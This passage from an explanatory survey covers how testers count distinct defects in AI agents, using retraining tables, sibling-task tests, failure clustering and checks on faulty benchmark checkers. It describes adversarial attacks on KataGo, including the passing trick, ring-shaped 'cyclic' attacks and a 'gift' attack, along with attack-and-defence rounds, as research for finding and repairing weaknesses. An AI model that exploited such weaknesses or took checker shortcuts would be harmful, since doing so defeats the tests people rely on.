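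Training a small set of added weights on the recorded failures again reduced the number of failures that a new search could find from 44 to one. But the searches before and after training did not use matched sets of problems, so this comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. In a second experiment, the added weights were trained on failures from 53 problems, and the searches before and after training used the same 54 other problems.

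| Material used for retraining | Problems with a failure, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8 |
| Correct solutions only | 8 |
| Failures from the quality-diversity archive | 2 to 4 |
| Randomly found failures | 2 |
| Failures from trying every kind and strength of edit | 2 |
| Only the most severe failures | 2 |

Training on failures helped, but the variety of the archive did not explain the gain. Shihab and Afrin attribute the gain to adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on inputs chosen to fool the model. This fits the idea of a single mechanism, because if all the failures share a defect, a few similar examples should teach the model as much as a varied set.

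The experiment does not test whether variety would help a model with several defects, because all 20 failures available for retraining came from the same kind of edit, which added false "verification" steps. The researchers had also planned to leave one kind of edit out of retraining and test on it afterwards, but every available failure came from that kind, which left nothing to train on.

Retraining did not fully remove the defect either. The worst score increase fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, and the model began to give higher scores to both correct and incorrect solutions. It became better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

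### Attacks on Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people usually can, has had the longest series of repairs of any trained agent. Players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to find weaknesses in KataGo. These attackers lost even to human amateurs.

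The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the version with the passing rule. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until just before the attacker captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 percent of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It worked equally well against the version without the rule, so the rule had not created the weakness.

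The passing rule is close to a minimal repair because it changed one decision and left the network unchanged. It stopped the first attack but not the second, which is good evidence of at least two defects.

The cyclic attack is harder to count. KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won only 5.9 percent of its games against a May 2023 version playing without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it won again with a slightly different ring.

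Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the attacks on later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also put their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program that uses a different type of network, a vision transformer.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker | Form of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
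| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Slightly different ring |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Another ring |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | "Gift" of two stones, no ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Larger, elongated ring |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Ring around a very small group |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Ring on a crowded board |

The gift attack is clearly different. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. Earlier training on rings did not prevent this mistake.

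### One cyclic defect or many

The ring attacks could all exploit one defect that retraining never removed, or several defects that retraining removed one at a time.

Some evidence from inside the network suggests a single defect. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The network's internal signals were similar up to layer 25, but a few in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on rings changed those signals in a similar way.

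KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed a mechanism in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points next to it, and Wu suggested that it does this by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This would work for a branching chain, but counts passed around a ring could include the same points repeatedly. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring corrected the error even when Wu kept the other important features.

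Wu thought KataGo's type of network was prone to this mistake because it passes information only between neighbouring points. The vision transformer doesn't have this restriction but is also vulnerable, so the design of the network can't be the full explanation. The transformer might still have learned a similar wrong way of counting, since rings are rare in ordinary games between copies of the same program.

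The results of retraining fit the other reading better. Learning to handle one ring did not protect KataGo from the next, even though the differences between rings seem minor to people. Wu was later asked on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the second study, whether the attacks were fundamentally the same. He called the gift attack distinct and the others cyclic, but said the network had many separate flaws in how it handles rings. The size of the ring, the space inside it and the condition of neighbouring groups can all change the correct move. An attacker finds one or two flaws that work and has little reason to look for more.

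The two readings may describe different levels. The network may lack a general understanding of rings and therefore make many separate mistakes about them. Those mistakes count as one defect if some minimal repair corrects them all, but retraining on a few rings is evidently not such a repair.

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every version of KataGo. With enough search, each version usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, while each attacker beat earlier versions. So the weaknesses exploited later already existed in earlier versions and were not side effects of the latest repair. But each version had trained against all the previous attackers, so we can't tell from these results whether training on the third ring alone would have stopped the first or the seventh.

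Two further experiments would help:

- Developers could train separate copies of KataGo on one kind of ring each and test every copy on fixed positions with the other kinds. If each copy improved equally on all of them, that would favour a single defect. If each improved only on its own kind, that would favour several.
- They could also replace the suspicious signals in layer 26 with those from a matching position in which the ring is broken. If this corrected KataGo's judgement for every kind of ring, the errors would at least depend on the same part of the network.

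### How repairs can mislead

A repair that works more broadly than intended leads to undercounting. If retraining on late braking teaches the delivery robot to drive slowly everywhere, it may also stop hitting obstacles on its left. In Go, examining more positions per move weakens both the ring attacks and the gift attack, although they exploit different weaknesses. A tester can check for such effects in runs that succeeded before the repair. If the robot now takes twice as long on every delivery, it has probably learned general caution.

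Retraining can also lead to overcounting if the agent merely memorises the examples. The robot might learn to brake at ten particular spots and still brake late everywhere else, so each new collision would seem to need its own repair. KataGo's success against the original attacker would have looked like a complete repair if nobody had trained a new attacker.

Some repairs replace one failure with another. A robot that learns to swerve away from obstacles on its left may start to leave the pavement on its right. A tester who records only "failed" or "passed" may conclude that the repair did nothing, even though it removed the original collision. One who looks only for collisions may miss the new defect.

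*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) describes coding agents that wrote attacks on the software of a simulated walking robot while another agent wrote defences, over eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attacks shifted towards the new defence itself. The researchers also ran the attacks without the defence and excluded from scoring any that then did no harm. A tester counting defects should list such attacks separately, because an attack that succeeds only when the defence is present points to a flaw that the defence introduced.

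### A cross-repair table

A tester can check for these problems by repairing the agent for one group of failures at a time and retesting every group. The procedure is:

1. Divide each group of failures into examples for retraining and examples for testing.
2. Starting from the original agent each time, retrain one copy on the examples from each group.
3. Retrain another copy, for equally long, on ordinary successful runs. This copy is the control.
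4. Run every copy on the test examples from all the groups, several times each.
5. Record the share of test examples in each group that no longer fail, and any failures in situations that the original agent handled correctly.

The figures in the following table are invented for illustration. A clustering algorithm has sorted a delivery robot's collisions into three groups by location: near the kerb (A), in the middle of the pavement (B) and at junctions (C). The columns give the share of test collisions that disappeared.

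| Retrained on | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs (control) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Group A | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Group B | 80% | 90% | 15% |
| Group C | 10% | 5% | 95% |

Some collisions disappear even in the control, so the tester subtracts that effect. If R is the share that disappears after a repair and R₀ is the share in the control, then:

net effect = (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

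Retraining on group A has a net effect of 83 percent on group B, and retraining on B has a net effect of 78 percent on A. Neither has a net effect of more than 6 percent on group C, and retraining on C does not help A or B. The tester should count A and B as one likely defect and C as another.

If retraining on any group instead helped all three equally, the robot might have a single defect, or each repair might have made it more cautious in general. If retraining on A did not help even on A's test examples, the robot might have memorised its training examples, or A might contain unrelated failures. If retraining on A helped B but not the reverse, A might contain failures from two defects and B from only one of them.

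The table gives better evidence for merging groups than for splitting them. Suppose group C contains both late-braking and left-side collisions. Retraining on examples of both could repair both, and the 95 percent figure would look like evidence of one defect. To find such a mixture, the tester can retrain on slight variations of a single failure and see which other failures in the group disappear. This test requires the full log rather than the archive.

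A retrained robot may never reach the obstacle, so the tester can start the run shortly before the original collision if the simulator allows it. The starting point should leave enough time for a correct action, or no repair could succeed.

The table can take a lot of training and testing. With 12 groups, the tester has to train 65 policies, five retrained copies for each group and five for the control, to average out chance differences in training. If each group has 20 test examples and the tester runs each one ten times per policy, the table takes 156,000 runs. The tester can reduce this work by comparing only the groups that look most likely to share a defect and reporting the others as untested.

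## Testing a proposed cause on new tasks

Testers can also check a proposed cause by keeping the agent the same and changing the task, whereas a repair test changes the agent and repeats the task. They keep the condition that seems to have caused a failure, change the rest of the task, and see whether the agent makes the same error. This requires no retraining or access to the agent's inner workings, so it suits language-model agents that testers can only run and observe.

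### Keeping the trigger and changing the rest

Suppose the delivery robot hits a bin on its left, and a developer suspects that it does not detect obstacles on that side. The proposed trigger is the obstacle's position. The developer builds ten new test cases with different streets, obstacles and light, all with the obstacle on the left, and a mirror image of each with the obstacle on the right.

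| Collisions, obstacle on the left | Collisions, obstacle on the right | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The side matters, as the developer suspected |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The robot often collides, but not because of the side |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The first collision depended on chance or on something the new cases lack |

Without the mirror images, the developer could not tell the first two results apart.

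### Why reading the log is not enough

Asking a person or a language model to read the log of a failed run and say what went wrong is quicker than testing a proposed cause on new tasks. However, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a label cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. For example, one widely used catalogue of agent failures includes poor checking of results, which is also common in successful runs.

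Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared language models' labels of an agent's first mistake with measurements of its chance of success. They took 47 failed runs of an agent that fixes software, restarted the agent many times from successive points in each run, and recorded how often it succeeded. Four language models also read the logs and marked the first mistake. For 66 percent of their 162 labels, the measured chance of success did not drop at the marked step. One of the models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

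Some of these labels may still be right. Many measurements used only about 16 restarts on each side of the marked step, so they could easily miss a small drop in the chance of success. The method also can't locate a mistake that the agent always makes. If an agent misreads a column heading on every attempt, its chance of success is zero from the start and can't fall. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so they were looking for mistakes that it sometimes avoids.

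*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends treating an explanation based on a log as a hypothesis and testing it repeatedly, because agents behave partly at random. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations by editing the suspected message or plan and rerunning the agents from that point, which confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of them. Each such test covers only one run, but new tasks can show whether the agent makes the error elsewhere.

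### How ProbeAgent tests an explanation

Huang and colleagues automated the search for failures and the test on new tasks in a system called ProbeAgent. It works as follows:

1. Start from a benchmark task that the agent fails, and build a variation with its own files, instructions and checker (the program that decides whether a run succeeded).
2. Confirm that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate language-model session then looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.
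3. Run the agent. If it fails, a language model writes an explanation that gives the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the trigger and the correct action.
4. Build "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data, the tools or the output format. Validate them in the same way.
5. Run the same agent three times on each sibling. A language model judges whether the explained error recurred.

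Suppose an agent totals a spreadsheet but stops without saving its report. A sibling task might ask for the result of a database query in a different file format. The error has recurred only if the agent again stops without saving.

Each sibling counts once, even if the error appears in all three attempts. With m siblings tested and the error present in ρ of them, the verdicts are:

- recurring behaviour, if m is at least 3 and ρ ÷ m is at least 2/3;
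- weak recurrence, if m is at least 3 and ρ ÷ m is above zero but below 2/3;
- task-specific, if m is at least 3 and ρ is zero;
- unverified, if m is less than 3.

The system proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them within its budget. Of those tested, 25 had too few sibling tasks for a verdict. Of the other 94, 48 (about half) did not recur in any sibling task, 26 recurred weakly, and 20 (about a fifth) met the standard for recurring behaviour.

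### What non-recurrence shows

The test does not show that the failure is task-specific. The explanation may have been wrong, the agent may have hit another problem before reaching the trigger, or the judge may have missed the error.

The agent may also have avoided the error by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent solved an average of 34.4 percent of the tasks per attempt. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent all five times. So on about 37 percent of the tasks, five attempts would include both a success and a failure.

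The table shows how chance could affect ProbeAgent's verdicts. It assumes that an explanation is correct, that the trigger causes the error in a fixed share p of attempts, and that the agent makes three independent attempts at each of three siblings. The probability that the error never recurs in these nine attempts is then (1 − p)⁹.

| Share of attempts with the error | No recurrence | Weak recurrence | Recurring behaviour |
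|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 20% | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

If an error doesn't recur on new tasks, that is therefore strong evidence against a trigger that causes it in half of attempts, but weak evidence against one that causes it in a tenth. Even at the lower rate, the error could be serious in an agent that many people use. Testers should keep failures judged "task-specific" in the log and mark their explanations as unconfirmed.

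Recurrence does not prove that the explanation is right, either. Every sibling keeps the trigger, so the test has no equivalent of the robot's mirror images. If an agent forgets to save its work in half of all tasks, it has about a 96 percent chance of meeting the standard for recurring behaviour, whatever the proposed trigger. Running the agent on matching tasks without the trigger would provide the missing comparison.

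### Grouping failures by explained cause

ProbeAgent also groups failures, but it compares written explanations rather than trajectories. Another model converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. ProbeAgent then subtracts the average embedding to remove what all descriptions of agent failures have in common. Huang and colleagues checked this step on 12 failures that they had sorted by hand into three types. The subtraction separated the types much more clearly. Average similarity was 0.70 within a type and 0.66 between types before the subtraction, and 0.03 and −0.14 after it.

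ProbeAgent links pairs with high similarity, leaves pairs with low similarity unlinked and asks a language model about some of those in between. A chain of such links can join unrelated failures, so each connected group must also satisfy a group-level constraint:

average similarity within the group − highest similarity between a member and an outsider ≥ μ

The margin μ is a setting. If a group violates the constraint, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until the group splits, then checks the parts. A group with one failure passes automatically. For each group, a language model then writes a description that must fit every member and none of the 15 most similar non-members.

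The constraint makes the number of groups depend on what else is in the log. A new failure that resembles one member of a group, but has no link to it, can raise the highest outside similarity and split the group. The count can then rise by more than one, even if the new failure has the same root cause as the old ones.

Huang and colleagues applied the system to 22 agent configurations, made from 15 models and seven harnesses. They collected 1,244 failures across 347 generated environments, and these failures formed 565 groups. They count each diagnosed error as a failure, so one failed run can contribute several. The system produced a satisfactory description for 536 of these groups. In one group, agents transferred a customer to a human but skipped the required closing steps. In another, they kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file.

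Most of the groups have little support. Of these, 361 contain only one failure each, and only 27 groups contain failures from more than one configuration. The largest group has 15 failures. Most of the variety also came from a few starting tasks. In a breakdown covering 16 of the configurations, five tasks accounted for about 94 percent of the groups, and a banking-support task alone produced 162.

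Configurations with more recorded failures tended to have more groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 52 groups from 143 failures in one harness and 16 groups from 37 failures in another. Huang and colleagues caution that these searches were not matched, so the difference does not show that the first harness causes three times as many kinds of error.

Only 161 of the 565 groups in this collection are linked to a sibling test, and 33 have a verdict of recurring behaviour. Even 33 may be too high, because each test belongs to an original environment. If the agent made several errors in that environment, a test of one explanation can count as evidence for groups that describe the other errors.

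### How the grouping rule determines the count

Huang and colleagues grouped the same 961 failures in several ways:

| Grouping rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Eight fixed categories | 8 |
| Linked pairs, no group-level constraint | 23 |
| Group-level constraint, one similarity threshold, no judge for pairs | 500 |
| Full method, margin of 0.05 | 505 |
| Full method, margin of 0.20 | 665 |

Without the constraint, there were 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. Adding the constraint raised the number of groups to around 500 whether or not a language model judged the uncertain pairs, so the constraint affected the number of groups far more than the judge did. At the widest margin, only 38 of the 665 groups contained more than one failure.

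The fixed categories are too broad to guide repairs. The "incomplete" category contains 264 failures that span 163 of the groups from the full method. An agent that plans a step without taking it and one that stops before delivering a file both leave the work incomplete, but they may need different corrections. The 163 groups are not necessarily separate defects, because some may describe the same tendency in different settings, such as stopping too early in a database task and in a legal one.

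Reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.02 lowered the number of groups in the full set of 1,244 failures from 659 to 565. The descriptions fitted new failures about equally well, with 89.3 percent agreement at 0.05 and 88.5 percent at 0.02. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 because it produced more groups shared between configurations. This is sensible for finding widespread errors, but it doesn't show that 565 is the right number of groups.

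### Why high agreement does not confirm the count

To measure agreement, Huang and colleagues set aside every fourth failure before grouping the rest. A language model then read each set-aside failure and chose the group description that fitted it best, or none. If it chose a group, the same model judged whether the failure had the same cause as the group's first member. Agreement is the share of assigned failures that passed this second check.

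Like purity, this measure hardly penalises splitting. If a tester divided the robot's late-braking collisions into "brakes late near the kerb" and "brakes late in the middle of the pavement", the judge could still confirm every new match, and agreement could reach 100 percent. The measure also excludes failures that match no description, so very narrow descriptions can score well.

The measure is better at detecting groups that are too broad, because a new failure in such a group may differ from the group's first member. Removing the group-level constraint lowered agreement from 91.8 to 78.0 percent in one evaluation and from 91.4 to 70.7 percent in another. These drops are small given that the number of groups fell by 95 percent.

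Two people checked a sample of 30 failures. For each failure, they saw the description of its own group and a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One accepted 28 of the 30 assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90 percent. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives. This suggests that the descriptions are accurate, but the annotators did not judge whether any groups should be merged, and the sampled failures came from at most 30 of the 565 groups.

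The rest of the process relies heavily on one language model, GPT-5.6-sol. It built and reviewed the tasks, explained the failures, judged pairs, wrote the descriptions and provided the reference answers used to measure agreement. It was also one of the models tested. If it regularly mistakes symptoms for causes, its answers may agree across several stages and still be wrong.

A simpler similarity rule leaves the same uncertainty. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 500 financial-formula tasks and recorded 142 failures. It counted two failures as related if the embeddings of their written diagnoses had a similarity above 0.8. By this rule, 81.0 percent of the failures were related to at least one later failure, 51.4 percent to at least five and 12.0 percent to at least twenty.

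These figures suggest that the agent kept making similar mistakes even though it was adding lessons to its instructions. They do not show how many defects the agent has. Two diagnoses may be similar only because both concern financial formulas, and a different threshold would change all three percentages. The percentages also depend on the order of the failures, since the last failure in a sequence cannot have a later match.

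### When the task is at fault

Impossible tasks, like those suspected in Space Invaders, can fill an archive with varied failures even if the agent has no defect. Faulty checkers have a similar effect. One may reject a correct file because of the spacing between values, another because of the order of the fields. A language model could then write two different explanations for failures that the agent didn't cause.

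Such problems are common in generated tasks. Huang and colleagues recorded 1,451 rounds of building and checking tasks. The reference solution or the do-nothing test exposed a problem in 349 rounds, and the reviewing model rejected the task in another 638. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a way to pass without doing the intended work. In 255, it found that the checker required something the instructions didn't mention.

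Some faults remained after this review. In a random sample of 20 accepted environments, a manual audit found one with a wrong expected answer and five others with wrong answers or ambiguous output formats. An automatic classification attributed only 5 percent of 940 failures to formatting or the harness. In nine environments where every tested agent had failed, the reference solution passed. This shows that the tasks were solvable, but not that their checkers would accept every correct solution.

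Established benchmarks have faulty checkers too. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, in which the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one of its changes removed. Most of the faults in the audit made checkers too lenient, which hides failures. Checkers that are too strict add failures that the agent did not cause, so the two kinds of error do not simply cancel out.

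Sorting these cases automatically can introduce the opposite mistake, which is to attribute the agent's own failures to the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system in which a language model investigates each failure by running code and tests. Its best version agreed closely with human judgements, but weaker models tended to make this mistake. A tester who discards every failure that such a model attributes to the task may leave real defects out of the count.

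### Using a planner to check that a task is solvable

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner to distinguish agent errors from environment errors. Its tool, AIProbe, generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task in the simulator. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's policy or model of the world. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If no plan exists, it records an environment error.

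A count of varied failures can be misleading, as the results for Lava show. In this grid game, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. AIProbe generated 10,000 tasks in each repetition. On average, the original agent failed 6,815 of them, and Mehta and colleagues counted about 6,776 of these failures as unique. However, the planner found that all 6,815 failed tasks were unsolvable. The agent had solved every solvable task, so the unique failures revealed no defect in it.

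Mehta and colleagues also planted defects in the agents. One version of the Lava agent lacked information about where the lava was, a second received no penalty for entering it, and a third had both defects. Each version failed an average of 2,138 solvable tasks, so the agent with two defects failed no more often than those with one. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, all three flawed versions made fewer than half as many errors as the original because they flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to prevent collisions. Even with unsolvable tasks excluded, agents with more defects may not fail more often.

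The planner can prove that a task is unsolvable only if it searches every possibility. In Lava, two planners found the same share of 10,000 tasks solvable. In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe's planner ran out of time on 7,711 tasks and classified 817 as unsolvable, while a simpler planner ran out of time on 8,569 and classified only 20 that way. AIProbe could not sort the roughly 7,900 failures in Bipedal Walker because that simulator is not fully deterministic, so the same plan may not work twice.

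The planner may find a successful plan even when the agent was not at fault, because it can try an action in the simulator and go back if the action leads to a crash. For example, it might steer the delivery robot around an obstacle that the robot's sensors could not detect in time. A policy relying on those sensors could choose that route only by luck.

Testers can sometimes do without a planner by comparing easier and harder versions of a test case. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool for testing trained policies. In its Cart Pole test, a failure counts as a bug if the policy can balance the pole from a steeper starting angle but not from a shallower one. Success on the harder version is good evidence that the easier one is solvable. The test found more than 100 bugs, but these are failing test cases, and one defect could have caused all of them. The rule also misses any defect that makes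 the policy fail both versions.
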